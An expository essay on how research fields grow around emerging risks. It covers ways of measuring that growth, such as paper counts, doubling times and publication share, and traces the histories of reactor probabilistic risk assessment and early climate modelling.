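# How research communities grow around emerging risks, and whether their growth can be forecast

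## What a research community is and how its growth is counted

A research community is a group of people who work on a shared set of problems and build on one another's results. Some communities form around a danger, such as an accident at a nuclear reactor, an asteroid on a collision course or an AI system that causes serious harm. Often a handful of people study the danger for years before a large field exists. Explaining why the field stayed small for so long and then grew, or judging whether anyone could have forecast the change, requires a definition of growth, because a field can publish more papers without gaining researchers and can receive more money without a large increase in papers or researchers.

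### Groups of about a hundred people

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn explained a paradigm as what the members of a scientific community share, and a scientific community as the people who share a paradigm. In a 1969 postscript he conceded that this was circular and proposed identifying the communities first. Their members have had similar training, have read the same technical literature and mostly agree about what good work looks like. For large groups such as physicists or organic chemists, membership is easy to establish from degrees, professional societies and journals. Smaller groups are harder for an outsider to identify, and Kuhn gave the example of the phage group, biologists who worked on viruses that infect bacteria, before it became famous. He suggested looking at who attends the special conferences, who sends drafts to whom and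 who cites whom. He expected this to yield communities of typically "perhaps one hundred members", sometimes far fewer, with the ablest scientists belonging to several. On this view, a field of several thousand people is a collection of many overlapping communities.

Kuhn also warned against mistaking a subject for a community. Heat and the theory of matter were studied for long periods without any one group specializing in them. A physics community formed only in the mid-nineteenth century, when parts of mathematics and natural philosophy merged. Similarly, a danger may be a subject of study before it has a research community, as when a few papers on it come from people who do not read one another's work.

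Kuhn expected that someone would find a systematic way to identify research communities. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, sorted 43 million papers by their citation links into about 105,000 clusters and treated each cluster as one community. In their reading, Kuhn did not think of a community as a group of researchers. That is hard to reconcile with his postscript, but they have a good practical reason to cluster papers, because a person can belong to several communities at once, while their method puts each paper in exactly one.

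In their account of graphene, large numbers of researchers moved over from neighbouring topics such as carbon nanotubes after a scalable way to make the material was discovered in 2004. Many of the communities they left went into decline. At least at first, this kind of growth comes mainly from scientists changing topics and adds few new scientists overall.

Young fields have unclear boundaries, so they have to be defined before their research can be counted. AI safety has no journal or database category that everyone accepts as its boundary. Staff at the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University defined it as research to ensure that AI systems do what they should in real conditions, with minimal adverse side effects. They labelled articles by hand, then trained a classifier to label the rest the same way. Their definition includes explainability and bias but excludes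 research agendas and most work on public policy. ETO calls its figures estimates. A count limited to research on catastrophic risks would be much smaller, so any count of AI safety research is hard to interpret without its definition.

### Papers, authors, working time and money

Papers are the easiest thing to count because large databases already list them, so bibliometrics, the study of research through counts of papers, authors and citations, mostly starts with them. But the databases are selective. NCSES's *Technical Appendix* (2026), from the US government's centre for science statistics, says the agency's own counts omit working papers, letters, editorials and anything without an English title and abstract. Since 2014 they have also left out a further 5 to 9% of articles each year, from outlets that fail quality checks. A field that shares its ideas in drafts and online posts may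 therefore be active for years before it appears in the counts. Secret research is missing too. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, found a visible drop in publication around the world wars, though they suspect that research continued in secret, possibly with more vigour.

Paper counts can also overstate a community's growth if researchers increasingly split single results into several papers. Historically, this seems not to have been a large problem. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study by Fanelli and Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists, which found that papers per scientist, adjusted for coauthorship, had not risen over the twentieth century. This suggests that the growth in papers roughly reflected growth in the number of scientists.

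Language models have weakened the link between the number of papers and the amount of research. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis that includes 2.1 million preprints, found that scientists who adopt the models to draft manuscripts produce between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on field and background. Fraud also adds to the total. NCSES's *Discovery* (2026) cites an estimate that the output of paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fake articles, doubles every 1.5 years. Growth in any paper count that runs past 2022 therefore reflects both more research and easier writing.

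Counting authors comes closer to counting people, but it gives someone who briefly works on a topic the same weight as a long-term member of the community. COVID-19 is the extreme case. Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2021), in *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, found 720,801 authors with at least one paper on the disease by August 2021. Only half of them had published at least five full papers in their career. About 28% published their COVID-19 work mainly outside the three subfields in which they usually wrote; one expert on solar cells had written about the epidemiology of infections among health workers. The most prolific author, with 227 items, was a news journalist at a medical journal. The data could not show whether a scientist had dropped earlier work to study COVID-19 or had added a paper while continuing it.

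Team size distorts author counts too, because longer author lists raise the number of names even if the hours worked stay the same. According to *The Memory of Science* (2016), the number of coauthors per paper in the natural sciences grew by about 4% a year for half a century. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most earlier trends continued after 2022. One exception was that coauthor teams in computer science began to grow significantly faster in Asia.

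Full-time equivalents (FTE) account for part-time work. One FTE is one person's full working time, so two half-time researchers count as one, and ten professors who each give a fifth of their week to a problem count as two. UNESCO's *Goal 9* indicator for the size of the research workforce uses this unit. The total can still change a good deal depending on whether researchers are defined to include doctoral students without stipends, volunteers or laboratory managers. Getting the data is a larger problem. National statistical offices survey employers, but a small new field has no such survey, and the usual substitute is a list of organisations with a guess at the staff of each. Such a list can easily miss people who work alone or inside a large university department.

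Funding is visible early because a funder can announce a grant before work starts. How much research it buys depends on wages, equipment and what the recipients choose to publish. NCSES puts the United States at 29% of the world's spending on research and development in 2024 but only 12% of its papers, while China had 30% of the spending and 31% of the papers. Papers per dollar are a poor measure of American research productivity, because businesses carry out 77% of the country's research and development, much of it product development, for which papers are not the main output.

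### Doubling time

Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. If a field of size N grows by a fraction g each year, then after k years its size is N(1 + g)^k. It has doubled when (1 + g)^k = 2, and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

k = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. At 4% growth, ln 1.04 is 0.0392, so the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0392, or 17.7 years. The same steps for faster growth give:

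| Annual growth | Doubling time | A field of 100 people after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17.7 years | 148 |
| 21% | 3.6 years | 673 |
| 33% | 2.4 years | 1,732 |

The gap between 21% and 33% looks modest as a pair of percentages, but within a decade one field is more than two and a half times the size of the other. (The popular shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works well at 4% and badly at 33%, where it gives 2.1 years.)

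The formula assumes a constant growth rate, which never lasts indefinitely. The standard description of the slowdown is the logistic curve, which starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Growth rates are also unreliable when the counts are small. A community that goes from five papers a year to seven over three years has grown almost 12% a year, but the increase may come from one productive doctoral student.

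### Why share matters more than the raw count

All of science is growing, so a field can double its output without increasing its share of the total. Bornmann and colleagues estimated the overall growth rate by fitting one model to four large databases, with a series that reaches back to the seventeenth century. They found that the cumulative number of publications grew by 4.10% a year, doubling every 17.3 years. The rate varied by period, and since 1952 it has been 5.08%, a doubling every 14 years. Annual output has recently grown at a similar rate, with NCSES figures rising from 2.19 million papers in 2014 to 3.53 million in 2024, or 4.9% a year. Most of the increase appears to come from growth in the number of researchers, which *The Memory of Science* puts at 4 to 6% a year between 1997 and 2012.

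Publication share removes this background growth. It is a field's papers in a given year divided by all the papers in the dataset that year, and Klavans and colleagues compare it to a firm's market share. If the field's output grows at rate g and total output grows at rate s, the share grows at (1 + g)/(1 + s) − 1. If s is 4.1%, a field that grows 4% a year has a flat share, even though its output doubles in under 18 years. The share of a field that grows 21% a year rises by about 16% a year, and at 33% it rises by about 28%. Dividing by the total also cancels much of the false growth that appears when a database adds new journals.

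A field's share of papers is only as reliable as the total used to calculate it, and some totals have changed sharply in recent years. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the preprint server arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and attributes part of the recent jump to AI tools. Submissions grew about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two, so a field whose arXiv output grew 33% a year from 2024 to 2026 would have lost share.

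Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section rose more than sixfold in those two years, according to the news outlet The Insider (2026). If the number of papers on a topic in that section had quadrupled over the same period, the topic's share of all arXiv papers would have doubled, but its share of AI papers would have fallen by a third. The share of all papers shows whether scientists in general are turning towards the topic, while the share of AI papers shows whether AI researchers are.

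### Attention, funding and research activity

People often say that a risk is "getting attention", which could mean that the public is talking about it, that funders are paying for work on it, or that researchers are studying it. These can happen years apart.

Epidemics clearly show the lag between public alarm and research. Ioannidis and colleagues found that the number of scientists publishing on H1N1 influenza peaked at 13,983 in 2011, two years after the pandemic began. The number peaked for Zika in 2017, the year after the World Health Organization declared an emergency, and for Ebola in 2016, as the West African epidemic ended. Studies take time to run and publish, so a paper count taken at the height of the alarm would have missed much of the response. Because the numbers later fell, extrapolating from the first two years after an outbreak would have overestimated the lasting size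 of the field.

Funding figures can overstate how much research is being done on a problem, because the money rarely all goes to research. Ioannidis and colleagues cite an analysis that put worldwide commitments to the COVID-19 response at $21.7 trillion by June 2021. Direct research activities accounted for $14 billion of this, less than a tenth of one percent, and vaccines and treatments for another $173 billion. A field is self-sustaining if it can attract money and people without relying on one small group or funder, and even a large, well-funded field may not be.

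### The fields that did not grow

Histories of research fields mostly cover fields that succeeded, and seldom cover topics that a few people worked on for years and then abandoned. Drawing lessons only from the successes is survivorship bias, which is widespread in research on emerging fields. Klavans and colleagues found over 25,000 documents in the Scopus database that use the phrase "emerging technology" in their abstracts. The vast majority pick a technology, declare it emerging and then describe it.

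They call growth exceptional when a community's share of publications rises by more than 8% a year, measured from its earlier peak to three years after the forecast date. In a typical year, only about 1.5% of all communities in their data both grew that fast and had at least 20 papers to begin with. Many tiny communities seem to last just a few years. About half of all communities had reached their highest share more than five years earlier, and 3.9% of those set a new record the following year. Topics do sometimes boom after long obscurity, but this is unusual.

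The bias matters most when one asks what caused the growth. Suppose that 1,500 of 100,000 communities grow exceptionally, and that 80% of those 1,500 had a dramatic accident in their past. A historian who studied only those 1,500 might well call the accidents the trigger. But if 40% of the other 98,500 communities had accidents too, then 40,600 communities had one, and only about 3% of those grew exceptionally.

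## Reactor safety from 1947

Research on reactor safety began decades before the accident that appears to have made the field grow. The US government had been paying people to study reactor accidents since 1947. In March 1979 part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and within a few years US regulators could not find enough specialists in reactor risk. The new specialists learned a method that was older than the accident.

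### A committee without a method

The first US regulator of nuclear power was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also made plutonium for weapons and promoted the civilian industry. According to *ACRS History*, by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC set up an advisory group called the Reactor Safeguards Committee in June 1947. The physicist Edward Teller, its first chairman, later compared the committee's popularity to that of a traffic cop.

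The committee knew too little about accidents to judge a design, so it relied on keeping reactors far from people. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), it set the radius of the empty zone around a reactor, in miles, at 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250,000-kilowatt reactor at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, needed a radius of five miles. Some of the zones extended beyond the site's borders, but the AEC could not close the reactors during the Cold War.

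In 1950 the committee said that it would be reassured by proof that a disaster had only a one-in-a-million probability. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the NRC's historian, follows the long search for such a number. General Electric, which ran Hanford, made the first serious attempt. In 1953 its statistics director there proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions, estimating the probability of each and combining them. Within eight months the company found that it could not get realistic results. It had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail, and its failure records did not suit the calculation. Bartel adds that its statisticians were unfamiliar with reactors and its engineers lacked training in statistics. The central idea of the later method was available 26 years before Three Mile Island, but hardly anyone had the training to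 use it.

The damage from a reactor accident was easier to estimate than its probability. WASH-740, a 1957 study by scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory of the worst accident they could imagine at a civilian reactor, estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission could only poll experts for the probability. Their answers came to about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), though some refused to give a figure because that would imply the number was knowable.

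Members of Congress asked for an update in 1964, expecting newer safety systems to improve the results. But reactors had become larger, and the new worst case was perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC again looked for probabilities to put this figure in context. According to Wellock, a contractor estimated one major accident per 500 years of operation, which would mean two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate put the odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The two estimates differed by a factor of at least 200,000. (Bartel attributes the second range to the contractor and does not mention the first estimate.) The AEC did not publish the update.

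### The dispute over emergency cooling

Until the mid-1960s, the AEC could tolerate this ignorance because it trusted the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, to hold whatever escaped from the core. In 1966 its advisers realised that the melted core of a large new reactor might break through the containment, and an AEC task force accepted this in 1967. From then on, public safety depended on preventing a meltdown, and therefore on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks.

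Engineers had little experience with emergency cooling systems. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes the tests that led to a public dispute over them. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a model core electrically, let its coolant escape through a break and injected emergency water. About 90% of that water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The model was only 9 inches long, against 144 inches for a real core, and differed from a power reactor in other ways too. But nobody had expected the result, and it cast doubt on the calculations that the AEC used to approve designs.

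The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, and in June 1971 issued interim rules for cooling systems. Critics, including the recently founded Union of Concerned Scientists, called the rules inadequate, and some scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared their reservations. Public hearings began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim rules.

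The dispute raised the demand for safety research well before any serious civilian accident in the United States. The AEC had been diverting money from such research to a new type of reactor. After the Idaho tests, its chairman asked the government's budget office for the first time for more money to study the safety of existing designs. The hearings also damaged the AEC's reputation. Congress split up the agency in 1974, and the NRC took over regulation in January 1975.

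### Sixty experts and a number nobody expected

By then the AEC had started the study that gave the field its method. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of the agency, asked to see the unpublished update of WASH-740. The AEC refused but promised a new study. In 1972 it hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the study, and Saul Levine of its own staff managed the work full time. Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who recruited Rasmussen, had doubts and asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The AEC had planned on a few staff members and about $200,000, but the work eventually took nearly 60 experts and several million dollars.

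Wellock's account strongly suggests that the agency's leaders wanted a report that would end WASH-740's influence. They fully approved the study in May 1973, after Rasmussen roughly estimated the probability of a core-melt accident with serious health consequences at one in a million, though he had done little of the detailed analysis. His team's draft, published in August 1974, put the probability of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, nearly 60 times what regulators had long assumed. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single faults that disabled several systems at once. The team expected most core melts to do much less harm than WASH-740 had suggested. The final version, WASH-1400, came out in October 1975.

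### How probabilistic risk assessment works

WASH-1400 was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a nuclear power plant. A PRA starts from a list of initiating events, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power. For each event, analysts draw an event tree, which splits into a success branch and a failure branch at every safety system that should respond. The paths through the tree show all the possible sequences that could follow, including those that end in damage to the core.

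The probability at each split comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failed system to the parts and human actions that could have caused the failure. Engineers at Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for a missile programme. If any one of several faults would cause the failure, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is a good approximation when they are small. If several faults must happen together and are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

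Consider an emergency pump with invented numbers. It fails if its motor breaks (probability 0.004), a valve sticks (0.005) or a worker has left the valve shut (0.001), so its total failure probability is about 0.01. A plant has two such pumps and needs only one. If the pumps fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Now suppose that the cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The simple event tree in GAO's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1985), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, has three failures that lead from there to plant damage:

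| Failure after the pipe breaks | Probability of failure | Accidents per billion reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor does not shut down | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Both emergency pumps fail | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Later removal of heat fails | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| **Total** | | **210** |

Each figure in the last column is the frequency of the pipe break multiplied by the probability of the failure. (The probabilities that the other systems work are so close to 1 that they hardly change the result.)

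The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the pumps fail independently. If the same crew maintains both, one mistake can disable both. With a one-in-1,000 probability of such a mistake, the chance of losing both pumps rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011. The middle row becomes 1,100 and the total rises almost sixfold to 1,210, though each pump on its own is nearly as reliable as before. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single mistake a common-cause failure, and leaving out such failures is one reason earlier estimates were absurdly low.

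A full PRA then models how the containment might fail, how radiation would spread and whom it would harm. Each stage uses the results of the one before, so a specialist in earthquakes, fires or weather can improve one part without understanding the whole reactor. Fault trees also helped with General Electric's problem of 1953, because both engineers and statisticians could read them.

Criticism of WASH-1400 gave the field a list of problems to work on. After complaints in Congress that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Hal Lewis in July 1977 to review it. In September 1978 they endorsed the method, but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainties and that the executive summary claimed too much. They also criticized the treatment of earthquakes, fires and human error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew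 its endorsement of the summary, and newspapers reported that the agency had disowned the study.

Levine, by then head of research at the NRC, wanted to fill these gaps. Bartel says Three Mile Island prompted most of the studies, which began about two months after the January decision. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied earthquakes, and Sandia National Laboratories studied fires and human error. The electricity industry's research institute began its own work on human error, and a West German team applied similar techniques to the Biblis plant. Almost all of this work addressed specific objections to a study that most of the newcomers could read themselves.

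Newcomers shared a sequence of steps and the use of fault and event trees, but as late as 1983 GAO found no single accepted way to carry out a PRA. Studies differed so much in scope and technique that their results were hard to compare. Officials worried that standardising too early would stop analysts from improving the method.

### Three Mile Island

The accident on 28 March 1979 began with a pump failure. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, but an indicator in the control room showed the valve as closed. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radiation escaped, but about 144,000 people left the area over five days.

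Regulators had assumed that the most likely cause of such an accident was a large broken pipe. Rasmussen's team had instead pointed to small leaks and human error, and Wellock calls its work prophetic. Bartel is more careful and more convincing, pointing out that the team had studied a different make of reactor and had not identified a sequence in which operators, misled by an instrument, turned off the pumps they needed. But the team had anticipated the type of accident, and that was enough to help the method's reputation. GAO records that a presidential commission and an NRC inquiry both recommended greater use of PRA, less than two years after the Lewis group's criticisms.

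In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the companies that owned US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Its staff inspect member plants, set standards for training and circulate lessons from equipment failures. The NRC set up an office to analyse operating data, because malfunctions like the one at Three Mile Island had occurred at other plants and nobody had put the reports together. It also stationed at least two inspectors at every site and tightened operator training. Much of this safety work was not research, so the number of people employed in reactor safety after 1979 would overstate the size of the research community.

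PRA itself spread within about four years. GAO's list of NRC-sponsored studies shows two plants in 1975, both from WASH-1400, and no more until 1981. By the end of 1983 there were 20 major PRAs, and power companies had paid for nine of them. Some of these companies had a commercial motive. For example, the owner of the Zion plant in Illinois commissioned a PRA to support its request for relief from certain NRC requirements. A full study could cost several million dollars and take two years. The field was closer to being self-sustaining than in 1975, when one government agency had paid for everything.

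Demand for trained people exceeded the supply. Between 1981 and 1983, the NRC received more PRAs from industry than it could review, and it put off work on the Zion study to concentrate on another plant. It started PRA courses in August 1982, and by October 1983 about 100 of its staff had taken at least one. That is an upper limit on the number of new practitioners, since the programme also served lawyers who needed only an overview. One of the NRC's research programmes explicitly aimed to increase the number of people who could do a PRA. An official told GAO that by late 1983 the NRC no longer had trouble finding contractors with the right skills. The shortage had thus eased less than five years after the accident, which would have been hard without a method to teach.

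### The rise and fall of the money

The US government was already expanding nuclear regulation before Three Mile Island, which partly contradicts the idea that the accident started the growth. OpenTheBooks, a group that compiles US government spending, lists the NRC's outlays as $180 million in 1976, $271 million in 1978 and $378 million in 1980. Outlays rose 51% in the two years before the accident and 39% in the two years that include it. The earlier rise was probably due in part to a new agency filling its posts, and these sums cover the whole NRC, including its inspectors and licensing staff.

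Research spending rose and fell more sharply. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported in 1986 that the NRC's research programme was less than half the size of its 1981 peak. The Environmental Research Foundation's *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #8* (1987), an activist newsletter, put the agency's 1986 budget at $401 million, with about a quarter for research. That is about $100 million, which implies a 1981 peak of more than $200 million. In current dollars, the 1986 programme was still twice as large as a decade earlier, but US consumer prices had nearly doubled, so inflation accounted for most of the increase. The National Academies committee also found that the NRC's research office had been losing competence for a decade, and faster after it merged with another office in 1981.

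PRA fared better than reactor safety research as a whole. In 1983, during these cuts, the NRC began a three-year, $25 million programme to reduce the uncertainties in the method. In 1990 it published a PRA of five plants that drew on 15 years of new data, and in 1995 it adopted a policy of using the method wherever the data were good enough.

Chernobyl did not reverse the cuts. The explosion in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 released far more radiation than Three Mile Island, but no US utility used that reactor design, and Walker and Wellock describe the NRC as a distant though interested observer. In January 1987 the newsletter reported a warning from the NRC's executive director that budget cuts might prevent the agency from finishing a key safety study. The larger response was international. In 1989 nuclear operators from many countries founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators,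 which does for plants worldwide much of what INPO does in the United States.

At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami after a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off emergency power, and three reactor cores melted. PRA specialists already knew of the danger. In 1975 Rasmussen's team had flagged the risk of a total loss of power, and the NRC's 1990 study had covered earthquakes and floods. Fukushima drew more attention to flooding and to accidents that affect several reactors at one site.

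It also gave a rough check on the 1974 estimate. Wellock's later book on nuclear risk, as quoted in Energy Central's *Finally! Risk Analysis of Nuclear Power Generation (maybe)*, cites a count of five core-damage accidents in more than 14,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is about one per 2,800 reactor-years, six times the rate of one per 17,000 in Rasmussen's draft. Counting Fukushima as one accident gives one per 4,700. The comparison is loose, because Rasmussen's team studied two American reactors at full power and mostly excluded external causes such as floods. Even so, the record is much closer to the draft's estimate than to one in a million.

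### Downs and Birkland

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes an "issue-attention cycle" in public concern. At first the public pays little attention to a problem, though some experts may already be alarmed. A dramatic event then alarms the public and makes people confident that the problem can be solved. Interest declines once they see what a solution would cost, but the issue still gets more attention than it did before the cycle began. Organisations founded during the alarm tend to survive.

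Much of this fits reactor safety. Experts had worried about accidents for three decades before Three Mile Island, research funding peaked two years after it, and INPO outlasted the boom. The start fits less well, because public alarm had been growing since about 1969 through disputes over radiation limits, waste heat and emergency cooling, with no single accident behind it. The decline in funding may also have a different explanation. US utilities had ordered no new plants since 1978, and a regulator with no new designs to license needs less research, whatever the public thinks. The public did not return to indifference either. In a poll after Chernobyl, 78% of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants.

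Downs wrote about attention and said little about who does the work. The political scientist Thomas Birkland comes closer in *After Disaster* (1997), which studies how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect American politics. In his account, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. It gives groups that want change an opportunity, which they can use better if they are already organised and have proposals ready. Three Mile Island meets the definition, and the PRA specialists at the NRC already had a four-year-old proposal.

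Regulators do not always adopt an available method widely after a serious accident. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, looking for air leaks with a candle, set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. Rasmussen's draft had been out for seven months, and his team added an analysis of the fire to the final report. The NRC changed its approach to fire protection, and some researchers began PRAs of fires, but the agency did not use the method widely for another four years. The core survived and there was no mass evacuation, so the fire put less pressure on regulators to question their basic assumptions.

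Levine had been trying to expand PRA research since 1976, and would probably have made progress without Three Mile Island, but more slowly. It seems unlikely that the accident could have produced a PRA profession by 1983 if the NRC had been no further along than General Electric was in 1953.

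## Climate modelling from 1955

Climate modelling grew without an accident like Three Mile Island. Its main tool, a computer simulation of the whole atmosphere, came from weather forecasting, and the first people to build one were hardly thinking about global warming. By 1979 a few groups had estimated how much the planet would warm, and decades of work by a far larger field have barely changed those estimates.

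### From weather forecasts to a model planet

In 1922 the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson published a scheme for calculating the weather. He divided a territory into a grid of cells, gave each cell a pressure, temperature and wind, and solved the equations that govern how air moves between neighbouring cells. He had tested it on eight hours of European weather, which took him six weeks with pencil and paper. The pressure change he calculated was about 150 times the real one. According to Spencer Weart's online history of climate science, hosted by the American Institute of Physics, meteorologists then gave up on the approach.

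The mathematician John von Neumann revived numerical weather prediction in 1946, when he began to promote it as a use for the first electronic computers. The US Weather Bureau, the Navy and the Air Force paid for a small group at Princeton. The group's first serious simulation, in 1950, covered North America with a grid of 270 points about 700 km apart and moved forward in steps of three hours. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to produce.

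In 1955, Norman Phillips, a member of the group, tried to reproduce the general circulation, the large-scale pattern of winds that carries heat from the tropics towards the poles. His model had two layers of air on a grid of 17 by 16 cells, and air that left the eastern edge came back in on the west. The computer had about five kilobytes of working memory. (*History of climate modeling* (Edwards, 2011) gives one kilobyte, probably because the machine stored about a thousand "words" of five bytes each.) Over a simulated month, the model produced a plausible jet stream and a realistic-looking storm system.

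Von Neumann used the result to raise government money for a long-term project. The Weather Bureau created a General Circulation Research Section the same year under the meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky, who recruited Syukuro Manabe from Tokyo (APS News, *This Month in Physics History*, 2025). The section became the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) in 1963 and moved to Princeton in 1968. It is now part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

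### What a general circulation model computes

A general circulation model divides the atmosphere into cells, stacked in layers above the Earth's surface. For each cell, the computer stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity. It then works out how these will change over the next few minutes, using Newton's laws of motion, the conservation of mass and energy, and the sunlight and heat that pass through the cell. The new values become the starting point for the next step. Modellers average the results of many simulated years to get a climate.

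A weather forecast starts from today's conditions and becomes less accurate with each simulated day. A climate simulation depends mainly on conditions the modeller sets, such as the amount of sunlight and carbon dioxide (CO2). It can get a region's average rainfall right without predicting any particular storm.

Clouds have remained hard to model because they are much smaller than a grid cell. Modellers use a parameterization, a formula that estimates the combined effect of all the clouds in a cell from the cell's average conditions. In some early models, a cell's entire cloud cover appeared or disappeared when the humidity crossed a threshold.

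Finer grids quickly become expensive. If the cells are Δx wide, the number needed to cover the Earth is proportional to 1/Δx². The time steps must also get shorter, because the calculation becomes unstable if a disturbance can cross a whole cell in one step, so the number of steps is proportional to 1/Δx. Multiplying the two gives

cost ∝ 1/Δx³

Halving the width of the cells therefore takes eight times as much computing. A computer 1,000 times faster lets modellers narrow the cells by only a factor of ten, even if they add no layers or new physics.

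Simulating the oceans took even more computing time, because ocean currents take centuries to settle. In 1969 Manabe and the oceanographer Kirk Bryan published the first model that joined an atmosphere to an ocean. Their Univac 1108, a supercomputer at the time, took 45 minutes to simulate one day of the atmosphere. At that rate, a century would have taken about 27,000 hours, or more than three years of non-stop running. Manabe and Bryan therefore simulated only three hours of atmosphere for every twelve days of ocean, and the run still took about 1,100 hours.

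### Why there were so few groups

Two other American groups joined GFDL in the early 1960s. Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa built a model at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado began its own in 1964. Many more institutions had modelling programmes by the early 1970s, but Edwards says the number grew slowly, largely because of the computing required. Modellers used each faster machine for finer grids, longer runs and more physics, so a serious model always needed one of the best computers available. A laboratory had to replace its supercomputer every three to five years, rewrite its code and keep trained staff. Even NCAR's group lacked the programming and computing capacity to try many options, as Warren Washington, who helped build its first model, recalls in UCAR's *Early history of global atmospheric and climate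 modeling at NCAR*.

Training was a bottleneck too. Phillips compared the early modellers to "a secret code society" whose craft passed from master to apprentice. Nearly all new groups started from an existing group's model, and researchers who moved to a new institution often took the code with them. UCLA was the most influential source, because it trained graduate students and shared its work freely. Probabilistic risk assessment was much easier to pass on, and US nuclear regulators were teaching it in short courses by 1982.

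### Manabe and Wetherald, 1967

In 1965 Mintz listed possible uses for the UCLA model, including long-range forecasting and "artificial climate control" but not the study of global warming. By then, measurements had shown that CO2 in the atmosphere was rising fast. CO2 absorbs heat that the Earth would otherwise lose to space, so more of it should warm the surface, but nobody had a convincing figure for how much. In 1963 the German meteorologist Fritz Möller had found that simple models gave wildly unstable answers. He told Manabe, who then decided to look into it.

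A full three-dimensional calculation required too much computing, so Manabe and Richard Wetherald reduced the atmosphere to a single column of air that represented the global average. They calculated how much radiation each level absorbed and emitted, and let rising moist air carry heat upwards, which most earlier models had left out. They also kept relative humidity fixed, so warmer air held more water vapour, a greenhouse gas that added to the warming. When they ran the model to a steady state, doubled the CO2 and ran it again, the surface warmed by roughly 2°C.

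Their 1967 paper was the first such calculation to include enough of the essential physics to seem plausible to experts. In a 2015 poll, climate experts named it the most influential paper on climate change. But it didn't immediately draw many researchers to the subject. AIP's *Climate Science as a Profession* (2025), also by Weart, reports that the annual number of climate change papers stalled between 1970 and 1975. In the mid-1970s, Weart thinks, it would have been hard to find a hundred able scientists who consistently worked on climate change. A hundred is about the size of one of Kuhn's research communities, and these scientists were scattered across a dozen disciplines.

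### How two models produced 1.5 to 4.5°C

In 1975 Manabe and Wetherald published a three-dimensional version of their climate model, with simplified geography. In it, doubling CO2 caused about 3.5°C of warming. By then newspapers were reporting disagreements among scientists, and the US president's science adviser asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the question. The Academy appointed a panel under Jule Charney, who had led von Neumann's meteorology group. The panel met in the summer of 1979.

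Modelling had become international by then. The year before, 81 scientists from groups in ten countries had attended a conference in Washington. But the panel concentrated on the two most complete models, one from Manabe's team and the other from James Hansen's at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York. For doubled CO2, Manabe's latest estimate of warming was around 2°C and Hansen's was 4°C. The panel took the midpoint, 3°C, and allowed an error of 50% either way, giving a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C.

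AIP calls this a rough-and-ready compromise. It was statistically crude, because two results give little indication of the spread that a hundred independent models would show. The two models were also not fully independent, since Hansen's team used Arakawa's method for computing air flow. But the panel had more than these two models to support its confidence. It also checked simpler one- and two-dimensional models, which left out different things and still gave roughly similar answers. Its members looked for any physical effect that could greatly reduce the warming and found none.

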